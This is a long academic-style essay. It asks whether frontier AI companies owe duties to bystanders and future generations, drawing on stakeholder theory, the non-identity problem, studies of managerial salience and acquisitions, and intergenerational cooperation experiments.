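Phillips replies that stakeholder theory was never meant to cover the whole of morality when faced with the worry that he abandons most of the people in danger. People and firms have many duties that do not depend on anyone's contribution, and setting up a business doesn't cancel them. In 2004 he argued against Albert Carr, who had compared business to poker, a game in which players may deceive each other in ways that would be wrong elsewhere. Phillips argued that a manager keeps all the duties of an ordinary person and takes on extra ones towards the firm's stakeholders.

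Philosophers call such background duties natural duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as duties people have simply because they are moral agents, and that they owe to everyone with some general feature, such as the ability to feel or reason. If there is a natural duty not to kill people, an AI company owes it as much to the farmer as to its largest investor.

When the harm is nearly certain, the duty not to kill protects the farmer better than stakeholder status would. Managers have to balance stakeholders' claims, so any one stakeholder can lose, but they may not weigh a duty not to kill against salaries and dividends. A company may close an office and dismiss its staff if that is fair to everyone involved, but it may not poison a village's well to keep the office open. If Phillips did count the farmer as a stakeholder, the farmer would still do badly, because Phillips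 ties a stakeholder's voice and share to contribution, and the farmer has contributed nothing.

Catastrophic AI risk is rarely so clear, and the farmer's position is much weaker when the harm is uncertain. Phillips's example of a general duty is not to harm the environment "unnecessarily". A manager who believes that a less careful rival will release a similar model next month can tell herself that the risk is necessary.

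Phillips holds that stakeholders who want a voice in the firm's decisions should have one, so an employee who thinks the risk too high is entitled to a hearing. Nothing in his theory entitles the farmer to one. The company alone decides whether it is meeting its duty to the farmer, and it profits from deciding that it is. Klosko cites research showing that people tend to judge moral questions in ways that suit their own interests. General duties therefore give the farmer a strong claim against obvious wrongdoing, but perhaps only token weight when reasonable people disagree about the risk.

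### Evan and Freeman's alternative

William Evan and Freeman had already offered a theory in 1988 that does not require stakeholders to have contributed anything. They drew on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth of their own and that nobody may treat them merely as a means to an end. *Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model* describes Freeman's view that managers have moral duties to stakeholders because stakeholders have intrinsic value and are not just useful to the firm.

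Their description of a stakeholder includes people whom a company harms and whose rights it violates. A company that exposed the farmer to a serious risk of death without asking him would arguably do both, if exposure to a risk is itself a harm. He would then be a stakeholder in the full sense, regardless of what he had written, bought or built.

On Evan and Freeman's theory, as *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* describes it, managers would then have to act as the farmer's agents, as they must for every stakeholder. An agent can serve several clients if they want roughly the same thing. But a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover could want the model released at once, while the farmer would rather nobody took the risk. Respect for persons requires the manager to consider both, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

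*Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model* makes the more basic criticism that Freeman's defence rests on the same moral foundation as the classic theory of the firm. Investors are persons too, and they can argue that respecting them means using their money as the company promised. Freeman did not develop the Kantian theory much further. *A Kantian Theory of Capitalism* attributes this to his growing interest in pragmatism, a philosophy that judges ideas by their practical consequences.

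Phillips, Evan and Freeman would all condemn a company that released a model it expected to kill people. They disagree about a release that is likely to bring large benefits but has a small chance of causing disaster. Phillips leaves managers to judge whether they are harming the farmer unnecessarily, but Evan and Freeman make managers the farmer's agents, so they would have to argue his case even if no engineer, campaigner or regulator had raised it.

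## Arguments for counting future generations and nature

It is hard to see how managers could act as agents, as Evan and Freeman wanted, for people who have not been born and may never be. Writers on business and the environment have faced a similar problem for decades, because a forest cannot complain, negotiate or sell shares. They first asked whether nature could be a stakeholder, and some later asked the same about future generations.

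### How the circle widened

The Finnish scholar Juha Näsi included nature in a diagram of a firm's stakeholders in 1980 but, as Laine notes in *The nature of nature as a stakeholder* (2010), gave no argument for including it. In 1995, the American management scholar Mark Starik argued for including nature because the stakeholder idea was not purely about human politics and economics, and because a company's existing stakeholders did not represent nature adequately. He admitted that adding it could be "a daunting endeavour".

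In 2004 Driscoll and Starik called nature "the primary and primordial stakeholder of the firm". According to *Engaging with the natural environment*, by Kujala, Heikkinen and colleagues, they argued that nature supplies firms with critical resources, usually without any economic exchange, and has coercive power over industry. Driscoll and Starik compared nature's standing with that of the general public and of future generations. But the argument from power applies only to nature, which can close a factory through drought, because people not yet born cannot affect a company today.

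Zsolnai (2006) argues in *Extended stakeholder theory* that nature and future generations are stakeholders, and his argument doesn't depend on their having power. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose theory of responsibility implies, in Zsolnai's reading, that a business has a duty to care for the beings its activities affect, whether or not they can give anything back. On this view, everyone a frontier AI company endangers is a stakeholder, including people not yet born. But the conclusion rests partly on Zsolnai's definition of "stakeholder", which covers every party that deserves moral consideration and no others. A manager who doubts that the unborn deserve consideration will therefore doubt the definition too.

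Jeurissen and Keijzers (2004), in *Future Generations and Business Ethics*, put more weight on moral theory. They argued that responsibility to future generations follows from moral rights, from justice and from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total well-being. After examining two cases, the use of finite energy sources and the protection of biodiversity, they concluded that future generations belong among a firm's stakeholders. They also wanted companies to join a "third arena", separate from government and the market, for debate about future generations' interests. The agreement of three rival theories strengthens their argument. But both of their cases involve later people who miss the fuel or species that an earlier generation used up, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no later people.

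In the master's thesis *Nonhumans As Stakeholders*, Shachat (2024) reviewed 64 publications from 30 years and found no consensus about nature as a stakeholder, or even about which non-humans were candidates. In *Particularizing Nonhuman Nature in Stakeholder Theory*, Kortetmäki, Heikkinen and Jokinen (2022) criticize researchers for typically treating nature as one vague entity. A manager who wants to respect "nature" still has to decide whether that means the river, the trout or the insects the trout eat.

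"Future generations" is just as vague. In Esade's *Why firms are unable to think about future generations*, the business ethicist Daniel Arenas asks how anyone can expect managers to consider people living in the year 3415. He sees "serious doubts" about whether future generations can be stakeholders, and thinks the sense of obligation weakens when nobody specifies whether it extends three generations or a hundred.

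### Duties that a list of stakeholders cannot record

Phillips and Reichart objected that if nature is a stakeholder because it belongs to a firm's business environment, as Starik argued, then so is everything else in that environment. In their view, nature counts only through human stakeholders who care about it. Applied to future people, this approach would make a child in 2080 matter to a company only as much as its engineers and customers cared about her.

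In *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, Orts and Strudler (2002) found the theory useful for thinking about people other than shareholders who have an economic interest in a firm. But the theory works by considering interests, and they argued that nature has none. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they pointed out that trees, mountains and salt marshes have no experiences and so cannot suffer. An individual animal may have needs, but a species does not need to survive, since evolution has always created and destroyed species. Even so, they held that firms have a moral obligation to respect nature that goes beyond any human interest in it, and that stakeholder theory cannot express this obligation.

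Orts and Strudler took a similar view of the law. A legal rule normally represents a community's decision that some conduct is wrong, so a company should not weigh up whether obeying it is profitable. They also did not think managers could fill the gap by putting a high enough price on nature. It is odd to choose a spouse for the expected financial gain, however good the estimate, and they thought it was similarly odd to base some environmental decisions on a price.

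The claim that a firm has duties concerning nature is easily confused with the claim that nature is a stakeholder. Kujala and colleagues cite Orts and Strudler as supporting stakeholder status for nature, while Laine counts them as opponents. Laine's reading fits Orts and Strudler's argument better.

Only part of that argument applies to future people. The child of 2080 will have a mind and needs, so she will have interests. She is excluded because she neither works for the firm nor deals with it. A person who never exists is more like the lost species, with no needs or experiences to consider. If the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths of everyone alive, that further loss may be impossible to capture in any list of stakeholders.

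*Stakeholder Theory Is Dead* (David, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that managers should treat ecological limits as constraints and not trade them against other interests. Some ecological functions have no substitute, and some damage becomes irreversible past a tipping point. A company can make up for a pay freeze with longer holidays, but no payment restores a fishery that has collapsed. The paper calls for lists of things a firm may not do, and for people inside the firm who can veto decisions on ecological grounds.

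A veto would at least give the environment real weight, unlike acknowledgement alone. Kujala and colleagues summarise an analysis of 50 Swedish companies' environmental reports, which found that the companies openly accepted a duty to the environment but usually described the environment as something they acted upon.

No harm is more irreversible than extinction, so the case for a fixed limit on extinction risk seems even stronger. That limit is hard to set, though. Biologists can estimate how much fishing a stock can withstand, but nobody has a comparable measure of how capable a model can be before it endangers everyone. Banning all risk would forbid nearly everything. If the limit is a small permitted probability, someone has to choose the number, which brings back some of the balancing that a fixed limit was meant to avoid.

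### No reciprocity and no known preferences

People who are alive together can help or hurt one another, and much of ordinary fairness depends on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that we cannot cooperate or exchange anything with remote generations, and that the imbalance of power is permanent. Today's managers can ruin the prospects of people in 2150, who cannot affect the managers' well-being. This imbalance is a particular problem for theories that derive justice from agreement between equals. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, calls it the mutuality problem.

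Whether future people have rights depends on what rights are for. On the will theory, a person has a right only if she can exercise it, by demanding that others comply or by waiving it. Future people can do neither. On the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to its holder, whether or not she can enforce it. The interest theory seems closer to how most people think about newborn babies, who can't demand or waive anything.

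Reciprocity can also take a looser form. Arenas compares it to giving blood, where the recipient cannot return the gift to the donor but may one day give blood to somebody else. Firms have benefited from institutions and public goods that earlier people built, and they can reciprocate only by passing something on. This argument applies well to AI companies, which depend on centuries of mathematics and writing. A company that caused human extinction would clearly have passed nothing on, though the argument doesn't determine how much companies owe.

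A different objection is that people who do not exist cannot yet have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they will have rights when they exist, and that actions taken now can violate those rights. A builder who fits a faulty gas pipe in a nursery that will open in ten years is not excused because none of the children had been born at the time.

Nobody knows what people in 2080 will want. For many purposes this hardly matters, because obligations can rest on needs that all human beings share, such as having enough to live on. Even without knowing future people's tastes, a manager can be confident that they won't want to die in an engineered pandemic. Ignorance matters more when a risk also brings a possible benefit. People today can only guess whether those born in 2080 would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster now in return for a cure for dementia, or would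 be appalled that anyone took it.

### A decision that changes who is born

The next difficulty is that the identities of these future people are not yet fixed. A child grows from one particular egg and sperm, so almost anything that affects when people conceive, or with whom, affects which children exist. The European Commission found that Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies among its 15 million or so participants. Most of those children would very probably never have existed without it. Products that hundreds of millions of people use every week presumably have a larger effect.

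Suppose an AI company can release a model in the spring or spend three more years on security. It releases the model in the spring, and criminals steal a copy. By 2080 engineered infections are common. People spend part of every year in quarantine and tend to die at about 60, though their lives are well worth living. The early release also moves jobs between cities, so different couples meet, and even couples who would have met anyway conceive in different months. Ruth is born in 2080. If the company had waited, Ruth would not exist, and another child, Owen, would have been born into a healthier world.

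It is hard to explain how the company has harmed Ruth. We usually think an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before, or worse off than she would otherwise have been. But Ruth didn't exist before the release, and she never would have existed without it. Owen can't complain because he never exists. The same reasoning applies to nearly everyone born in 2080, so the company seems to have made the world much sicker without harming any of them.

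This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made central to the subject in the 1980s. Carey, a political theorist at Durham University, traces it to combining two ordinary ideas: that present actions determine which people will exist, and that to harm someone is to make her life go worse than it otherwise would have. Some philosophers conclude that people like Ruth have no rights against those whose choices led to their existence. Others hold that a company can wrong Ruth without harming her.

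Parfit thought it should make no difference to our decisions whether the same people exist either way. He imagined a choice between two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a rare condition and treat the fetus. The other would test women before they conceived and advise those affected to take a treatment and wait two months, after which the condition would have gone. Each would prevent the same handicap in the same number of cases. The first would help children who were going to be born anyway, while the second would lead to different children being born. If the two programmes seem equally worth funding, the company's choice in the spring mattered just as much as if Ruth would have existed anyway.

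Another reply changes the definition of harm. On a threshold account, an action can harm a person by bringing her into existence below some decent level of well-being, even if she could not have existed above it. If constant quarantine and an early death put Ruth below that level, the company has harmed her. But this account misses some harms. Stealing a millionaire's new convertible surely harms him, yet it would not push him below any plausible threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a combined account, which counts an action as harmful if it either makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been or leaves them below the threshold. That account would cover both Ruth and the millionaire.

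This is enough to make Ruth a stakeholder if stakeholders are defined as those affected, though someone still has to set the threshold. By this standard, a company could leave the people of 2080 far worse off than their predecessors without harming any of them, as long as it kept them just above the threshold.

### When there is nobody left to harm

If the stolen model had led to extinction, Ruth would never have existed. The threshold account would then apply to nobody, because a person who never exists is not below any level of well-being. Duties to whoever will exist would also apply to nobody, whereas in the nursery case some children will attend, whoever they turn out to be. It also seems implausible that possible people have a right to be born, since a couple who decide to have no children do not wrong the children they might have had.

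A disaster that kills everyone would kill around 80 million more people than one that kills 99% of humanity. It would also prevent the existence of the survivors' descendants, who might have lived for thousands of years of further generations. Defining stakeholders as those who are affected leaves these descendants out, because they never exist to be affected. A company would have to consider later generations if it risked leaving them sick, but not if it risked preventing their existence, which has the perverse result that its list of stakeholders gets shorter as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

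Many philosophers respond that some outcomes are better than others even if they are not better for anyone in particular. On this impersonal view, a world in which people go on living good lives is better than an empty one, and managers have a reason to protect it. This handles both Ruth's case and extinction. But it also suggests that people have some duty to create happy children, which most of us don't believe, although the duty might be weak and easy to override. It also makes nobody a stakeholder, because the duty not to end humanity would be of the kind that Orts and Strudler described, serious but owed to no particular party.

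Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Environmental Ethics*, looks instead for something that exists now and has moral significance of its own, and proposes *Homo sapiens* as a whole. Extinction would happen to the species, so there would be a victim. But Sober's doubt about other species applies here too, because it isn't clear that humanity needs anything beyond what individual humans need.

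Extinction would also defeat many hopes of people now alive. Parents want their children to have lives of their own, and scientists want others to continue their work. If people can have interests in what happens after their deaths, extinction would damage those interests as well as kill everyone. The loss is then greater even without counting people who would never be born, but on this argument the future counts only as much as living people care about it.

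### Children who are already here

Much of the case for caution holds whether or not future generations and nature count. Everyone now alive is exposed to the risk, and the deaths of eight billion people would be a catastrophe on every view described here. The non-identity problem does not apply to them, because they exist whatever the company decides.

Some people alive today will live through much of the century. A girl born this year will be 54 in 2080. She has a name and a birth certificate, so she is an "identifiable" individual, as Freeman and Reed required in 1983, and she already bears a risk, as Clarkson's definition requires. Many of the harms that people describe as falling on future generations would fall on her.

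Arenas and Rodrigo (2013), in *The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics*, recommend that business ethics concentrate on generations that overlap with our own. This avoids most of the philosophical difficulties, and managers find it easier to care about people close to them. Esade describes several reasons for a firm to consider these generations. The firm will need new staff to carry on its projects, and retiring managers want their successors to continue work they were proud of. The reason that matters most for AI is that a firm's stakeholders have families. Arenas argues that they would not willingly cooperate with a company if they knew its actions would hurt their children.

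That gives a child some influence if her parents know about the danger and work for the company, invest in it or buy from it. Staff at a frontier AI company may well know about the danger, but the farmer who never uses AI may not. He also has no cooperation to withdraw, so his daughter gains nothing from this argument, although she faces the same risk.

Measures that prevent extinction within the lifetimes of today's children would also benefit every later generation, even if managers never considered those generations. The interests of present and future people diverge when a danger grows slowly enough to spare today's children, and when managers must decide how much to give up to reduce a risk. Protecting the eight billion people alive today might justify delaying a release by one year but not by ten, if the delay also kept a useful medicine from people who needed it. Whether a ten-year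 delay would be justified could depend on how much future people count.

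## Studies of which stakeholders managers heed

A manager may accept all the arguments for counting future people and still never think of them when she approves a release. Most research on which groups managers do think about uses a model from Mitchell, Agle and Wood's *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997). Google Scholar listed more than 12,600 citations of that article by March 2019, according to the review *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019).

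### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Mitchell and his co-authors wanted to explain salience, which is how much priority managers give one party's claim over competing claims. They started from Freeman's broad definition of a stakeholder to avoid excluding anyone arbitrarily, then proposed that managers respond to three attributes.

A party has power if it can use force, money or symbolic pressure, such as public shaming, to get a firm to do something it would not otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper under the norms of their society. Its claim is urgent if the matter is important to the party and cannot wait. A supplier who wants a reply by Friday about the colour of a brochure does not have an urgent claim, because the matter is not important enough to the supplier.

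Earlier definitions of a stakeholder often mixed power with legitimacy. Mitchell and colleagues treated them separately because each can exist without the other. A blackmailer has power over a firm but no legitimate claim on it. A cleaner whose employer owes her wages has a legitimate claim but may have no way to enforce it.

The three attributes produce seven classes of stakeholder, and the model predicts that salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive. The last column of the table applies the classes to a frontier AI company.

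| Class | Attributes managers perceive | Predicted salience | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | A hacking group that could steal a model but has shown no interest |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A charity that would like free access to a chatbot |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone protester whom managers think deluded |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | A large investor with no current complaint |
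| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | A hacker who will publish a stolen model tomorrow unless the company pays |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | Poor households whose wells a data centre is draining |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy and urgency | High | A regulator that is about to block a release |

If managers perceive none of the attributes in a party, the model doesn't class it as a stakeholder at all.

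Managers' perceptions can be wrong, and so can those of the people at risk. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living near a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. Their claim on the plant is extremely urgent, but they may not know it and so may not press it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a lone picketer outside Acme Chemical's headquarters, whose sign says that the end of the world is coming and that the company is the cause. He is a "demanding" stakeholder, because his claim is urgent but he has neither power nor legitimacy. Acme's managers may find him irritating, but they otherwise ignore him.

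If AI is as dangerous as some of its developers believe, the farmer who never uses it is in much the same position as the plant's neighbours. Some executives at frontier AI companies today would partly agree with a sign like the picketer's, though Mitchell and colleagues presumably chose a message that readers would find absurd.

The theory of salience is descriptive, and Mitchell and colleagues write that they are not arguing that managers should attend to any particular class. They do make one moral assumption, that the three attributes identify the parties managers should notice at all. They leave it to others to decide how much priority each party deserves.

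### Where the public and future people fall

The farmer's class depends on what the manager believes. He has no power over an AI company. A manager who thinks that nobody may expose strangers to mortal danger, and that the danger is close, will see his claim as legitimate and urgent. That makes the farmer a dependent stakeholder, who must rely on the manager's goodwill or on someone more powerful. If she thinks any catastrophe is decades away, she will see his claim as legitimate but not urgent, which puts him in the discretionary class with the charity. If she thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction, he is not a stakeholder.

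A child who will be born in 2080 has a weaker position. Her legitimacy is disputed, and her claim seems far from urgent because she won't need anything for another 54 years. But the decision that could ruin her life or prevent her birth might be due this spring, and nobody could reverse it later. If urgency depends on when the decision is made, her claim is as urgent as the farmer's. A manager is unlikely to see it that way without prompting, so future people probably start out as discretionary stakeholders or not as stakeholders at all.

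Parties can change class. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska in 1989. Local residents, seabirds and marine mammals had legitimate and urgent claims but little or no power over Exxon. They moved from the dependent class to the definitive one when Alaska's government and the courts, which had both power and legitimacy, took up their cause. Since these victims included animals, a party can evidently gain salience without speaking for itself.

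Something similar could happen to people exposed to AI risk. A regulator, a large investor or the company's own engineers could use their power on these people's behalf. A test result showing that a model was close to helping someone build a biological weapon would make the farmer's claim look more urgent. A law that required companies to consider future people would give the child's claim more legitimacy.

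The oil spill was an easier case, though. Anyone could see the oil on the beaches, and Exxon was still there to pay for it. Guardians for the farmer and the child would have to act before any harm occurred, while the company could still deny that there was a danger. The guardians might also have other priorities. For example, a government might worry about dangerous AI but want its own companies to develop it first.

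### What managers have told researchers

Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs?*, tested the model on data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms. They found strong support for the link between the attributes and salience, and some significant relationships among the executives' values, salience and the firms' social performance. They found no link between salience and financial performance. They concluded that researchers should keep developing normative stakeholder theory.

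Two of the three researchers had helped devise the model, and the data came from the executives' own reports. An executive who has decided that employees matter will probably also describe their claims as legitimate, if only to be consistent, so some of the correlation may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the study with small-business managers, and their results only partly matched the original.

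In *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers*, Parent and Deephouse (2007) looked more closely at two organisations, the organising committees for the Pan American Games and the Games of La Francophonie. They combined several methods but relied mainly on interviews with managers at three levels of seniority. Stakeholders with more attributes were again more salient to managers. Power had the greatest effect, followed by urgency, then legitimacy.

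Most of the stakeholders in Parent and Deephouse's study were definitive, dominant or dormant, and parties in all three classes have power. Dependent stakeholders, who have an urgent and legitimate claim but no power to press it, were rare. Perhaps few such people have a stake in a sporting event, or perhaps the managers did not notice them. Parent and Deephouse also found that a manager's level and role affected whom she identified as a stakeholder, which suggests that some managers overlook at least some parties.

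Boesso and Kumar (2009), in *An investigation of stakeholder prioritization and engagement*, gathered data from 244 managers in Italy and the United States. The combination of power and legitimacy most influenced how managers ranked competing claims. The sporting committees had put urgency ahead of legitimacy, possibly because the opening date of their games is hard to move.

Boesso and Kumar also compared managers' priorities with what their firms voluntarily disclosed in annual reports. They found some evidence that firms made more effort to inform the groups that managers ranked higher. Disclosure is better evidence than opinion alone, but a company can write about its neighbours without changing anything for them. They also warn that the managers were reporting their own views and that annual reports are a limited measure of engagement.

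If power matters more than the other attributes, the original model overstates the farmer's salience. It assigns moderate salience to dependent, dominant and dangerous stakeholders alike, but managers who behaved like those on the sporting committees would rank him below anyone who could hurt or help the company.

None of these studies has findings on future people. A researcher could easily add "people born after 2050" to a questionnaire about employees and customers, but many managers would probably give the socially acceptable answer. Any conclusion about future people is therefore an inference from how managers treat other parties without power, and that inference is discouraging.

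### Disputes about the model

A review by Khurram and colleagues summarises three weaknesses that Neville, Bell and Whitwell identified in the model in 2011. They argued that urgency does not help to identify stakeholders. Being in a hurry does not by itself give the picketer a stake in Acme Chemical. They also argued that the kind of legitimacy that affects salience is mainly the moral legitimacy of a party's claim. Finally, they objected to treating the attributes as either present or absent, since a party can have a little power or a great deal.

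Defining legitimacy as moral soundness rather than social acceptance would suit future people better, because their claim on a company could be morally sound even if society had no settled view of it. But a manager would still have to recognise that the claim was sound, and legitimacy mattered least of the three attributes on the sporting committees. If the attributes are matters of degree, a manager who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe could no longer dismiss the farmer's claim as not urgent, but she could still call it only slightly urgent.

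Khurram and colleagues reviewed 57 articles from the two decades after 1997. Over that period, researchers raised the number of proposed attributes from three to seven and paid increasing attention to managers' own values and roles. But Khurram and colleagues found almost no research on managers who misjudge a party's claim. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk. A plant manager who doesn't know that the reactor is failing will rank the neighbours too low, however much she cares about them, and an AI company whose tests miss a dangerous capability will rank everyone too low.

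The model's creators and a new colleague assessed it in *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2019). The paper categorises the contributions of the most influential later papers and compares the issues of 1997 with those at the time of writing. It also uses main path analysis, a quantitative technique that traces how a field develops, usually through citations. These methods are good at showing how much a paper has influenced other researchers, but less useful for showing whether managers behave as it predicts.

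### What executives obtained when they sold their companies

Managers can easily tell a researcher that employees matter without acting on it. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) studied what executives and directors did when protecting other people might have meant giving something up. More than 30 American states have constituency statutes, which allow a company's leaders to consider employees, suppliers, communities and others when deciding whether to sell the company. States passed these laws during the era of hostile takeovers, partly out of concern for workers and others whom takeovers could hurt. Pennsylvania's 1990 statute lets directors consider the effects of an action on "any or all groups affected by such action", which is close to Freeman's broad definition of a stakeholder.

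The researchers examined sales to private equity firms, which have strong incentives to maximise the financial return on the companies they buy. Employees often suffer after such sales, so leaders who cared about them had good reason to ask for protection. The sample covered all 110 such sales between 2000 and 2019 of public companies of significant size whose home states had a constituency statute. The sales spanned 17 states.

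In most of the sales, the two sides bargained hard over the terms. Shareholders received well above the earlier share price. Executives and directors profited from their own shares and often secured extra payments or commitments to keep them on after the sale. Employees, customers, suppliers and communities generally got nothing. A small minority of the agreements contained some protection for these groups, but Bebchuk and his co-authors judged it mostly cosmetic.

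Bebchuk and colleagues considered several explanations. Leaders might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, worried that shareholders would vote the sale down, or absorbed the norm that shareholders come first. They might also have expected courts to follow *Revlon*, a Delaware decision that requires directors selling control of a company to seek the best price for shareholders. The researchers thought incentives the most plausible explanation, because leaders have little to gain from protecting stakeholders beyond the point where it serves shareholders. They also worry that relying on leaders' discretion could raise false hopes and reduce pressure for laws that would protect people.

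The study sampled only completed sales, so it would miss any case in which a board turned a buyer down to protect its workers and no sale followed. Some employees and suppliers were also already protected by contracts, unlike the farmer and the child of 2080. In a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers acknowledge that existing contracts may entitle people to benefits if the new owner dismisses them or stops buying from them, but reply that states passed the statutes because such contracts were not enough.

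The timing of the sales might also matter, since most took place before stakeholder language became fashionable. In August 2019 the heads of more than 180 large American companies signed a Business Roundtable statement promising to deliver value to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022), in *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, therefore examined 122 acquisitions of at least $1 billion each that companies announced during the pandemic. They again found that leaders had failed to look after stakeholders, although the pandemic had increased the risks those people faced.

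Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) accept much of this record but explain it differently. In *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals*, they call concern for stakeholders "virtually non-existent" in mergers and acquisitions, even at companies that embrace it in everyday business. Their main example is Twitter, which pursued many stakeholder goals before Elon Musk bought it. Board Agenda, a corporate governance publication, reports their view that American directors' duties allow them to write commitments to stakeholders into a sale agreement, and that Twitter's board could have constrained Musk but "stepped aside".

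In response to a separate study of the Twitter sale by Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo, a lawyer writing on JD Supra, which publishes legal commentary, found the outcome unsurprising because Delaware law lets directors consider stakeholders only to a limited extent. That is a reasonable defence of a board bound by Delaware law, but a weaker one for the boards in the 110 earlier sales, where state law expressly permitted directors to consider other groups. Some of those directors may have feared lawsuits in case their own courts followed Delaware anyway, but they could still have asked for something small, such as a few months' severance pay.

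In the 110 sales, leaders looked after their own interests and neglected everyone else's. This suggests that directors lack an incentive to consider stakeholders during a sale, rather than forgetting about them as "amnesia" implies. A reminder from lawyers or investors might be enough to correct forgetfulness, but if the problem is incentives, somebody has to change them.

The evidence is more mixed when a company is not being sold. In *A Test of Stakeholder Capitalism*, Gadinis and Miazad (2022) interviewed people about how companies had used stakeholder feedback during the pandemic, and concluded that it had helped the companies. One of their cases is Clorox, the American maker of bleach and disinfectant wipes, which supplied healthcare facilities and lost market share among ordinary consumers. Leaders may treat employees and customers better when they expect to need them next year than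 when they are about to hand the company to someone else. But Gadinis and Miazad's argument depends on stakeholders giving companies useful information, which people who have not been born cannot do.

An executive's incentives are also different when the danger is a catastrophe. An executive who sells a company and leaves loses nothing when the buyer lays off its staff, but an engineered pandemic could kill her and her children as easily as the farmer, so she has a selfish reason to prevent it. However, she would also collect a large part of the profit from an early release while bearing only her own small part of the danger. She might therefore accept a risk that the farmer, who gets none of the profit, would refuse.

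## Experiments on sacrifice for later generations

A manager gives up nothing by answering a survey, so her answers cannot show what she would sacrifice for people who come after her. Experimenters can test this more directly by paying people according to their choices and letting those choices determine what the next group can earn. Most of this research grew out of concern about overfishing and climate change, not AI.

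### A shared pool and a binding vote

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five strangers form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills to 100 for five new players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

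A fair share is therefore 10 units. A purely selfish player takes 20, because what happens to the pool afterwards doesn't affect her pay and her successors can't reward or punish her.

The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and started 20 pools. Although 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full when that generation began. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

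A rough calculation shows how groups could fail even when most players meant well. Suppose that restrained players take exactly 10 units and greedy ones take 20. A single greedy player then raises the total to 60, so the pool survives only if all five players hold back. If each has a 68% chance of doing so, the pool survives about 15% of the time.

In another 20 pools, each player proposed an amount and all five then received the median proposal, so three players who wanted 10 units could save the pool even if the other two wanted 20. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. On the same rough calculation, the new rule alone would raise a generation's chance of saving its pool from 15% to 81%. The share of players who proposed 10 units or fewer also rose, to 88%, which would bring the chance to nearly 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people will make a sacrifice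 only if others do too, and that a vote removes their fear of being the only one.

The vote worked only because most players already cared about their successors. In an ordinary game about a shared resource, even a selfish person may vote for restraint because she benefits from it, but here all the benefits go to later players. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did. If voting only gives confidence to people who already feel responsible, it won't help a company whose leaders mostly don't care.

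Hauser and colleagues also tried a vote that bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take as much as they liked. If the three voters settled on 10 units each, the pool failed if the other two took more than 20 between them. In simulations using players' actual decisions, 84% of pools survived after 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial one.

A safety agreement among only some frontier AI companies would resemble the partial vote, because one careless release might cause a catastrophe even if every other company were careful. Restraint is harder for the companies than it was for the players. A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a player lost nothing when others in her generation took more. The players also knew exactly where the limit was, and AI companies don't.

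People can still put pressure on each other without a binding rule. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation in a similar game. Groups were unlikely to reach the target without punishment, and punishment only partly succeeded in sustaining cooperation over several generations. Public criticism of a careless AI company might have a similarly limited effect unless rules bind the whole industry.

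### A spokesperson for the next group

A board's decision already binds its company, so what matters is whether the board chooses restraint. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) studied groups of students in a similar position at a Japanese university. Each group of three had ten minutes to agree on one of two options. Option A gave the first group 3,600 yen to divide, and option B gave it 2,700 yen. Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for every later group, while choosing B left them unchanged. If the first four groups all chose A, the fifth could not earn anything from the game.

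Only 7 of 25 ordinary groups (28%) chose B, although the decision bound all three members and cost the group only a quarter of its money. In the pool game, players gave up half of what they could have taken. Perhaps people hold back more when the alternative is total ruin for their successors, but the games differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) cites another experiment in which discussion followed by a majority vote was not enough to protect later groups.

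In 35 other groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This spokesperson had no veto, and her pay depended on the group's choice just as the others' did. Of these groups, 21 (60%) chose B.

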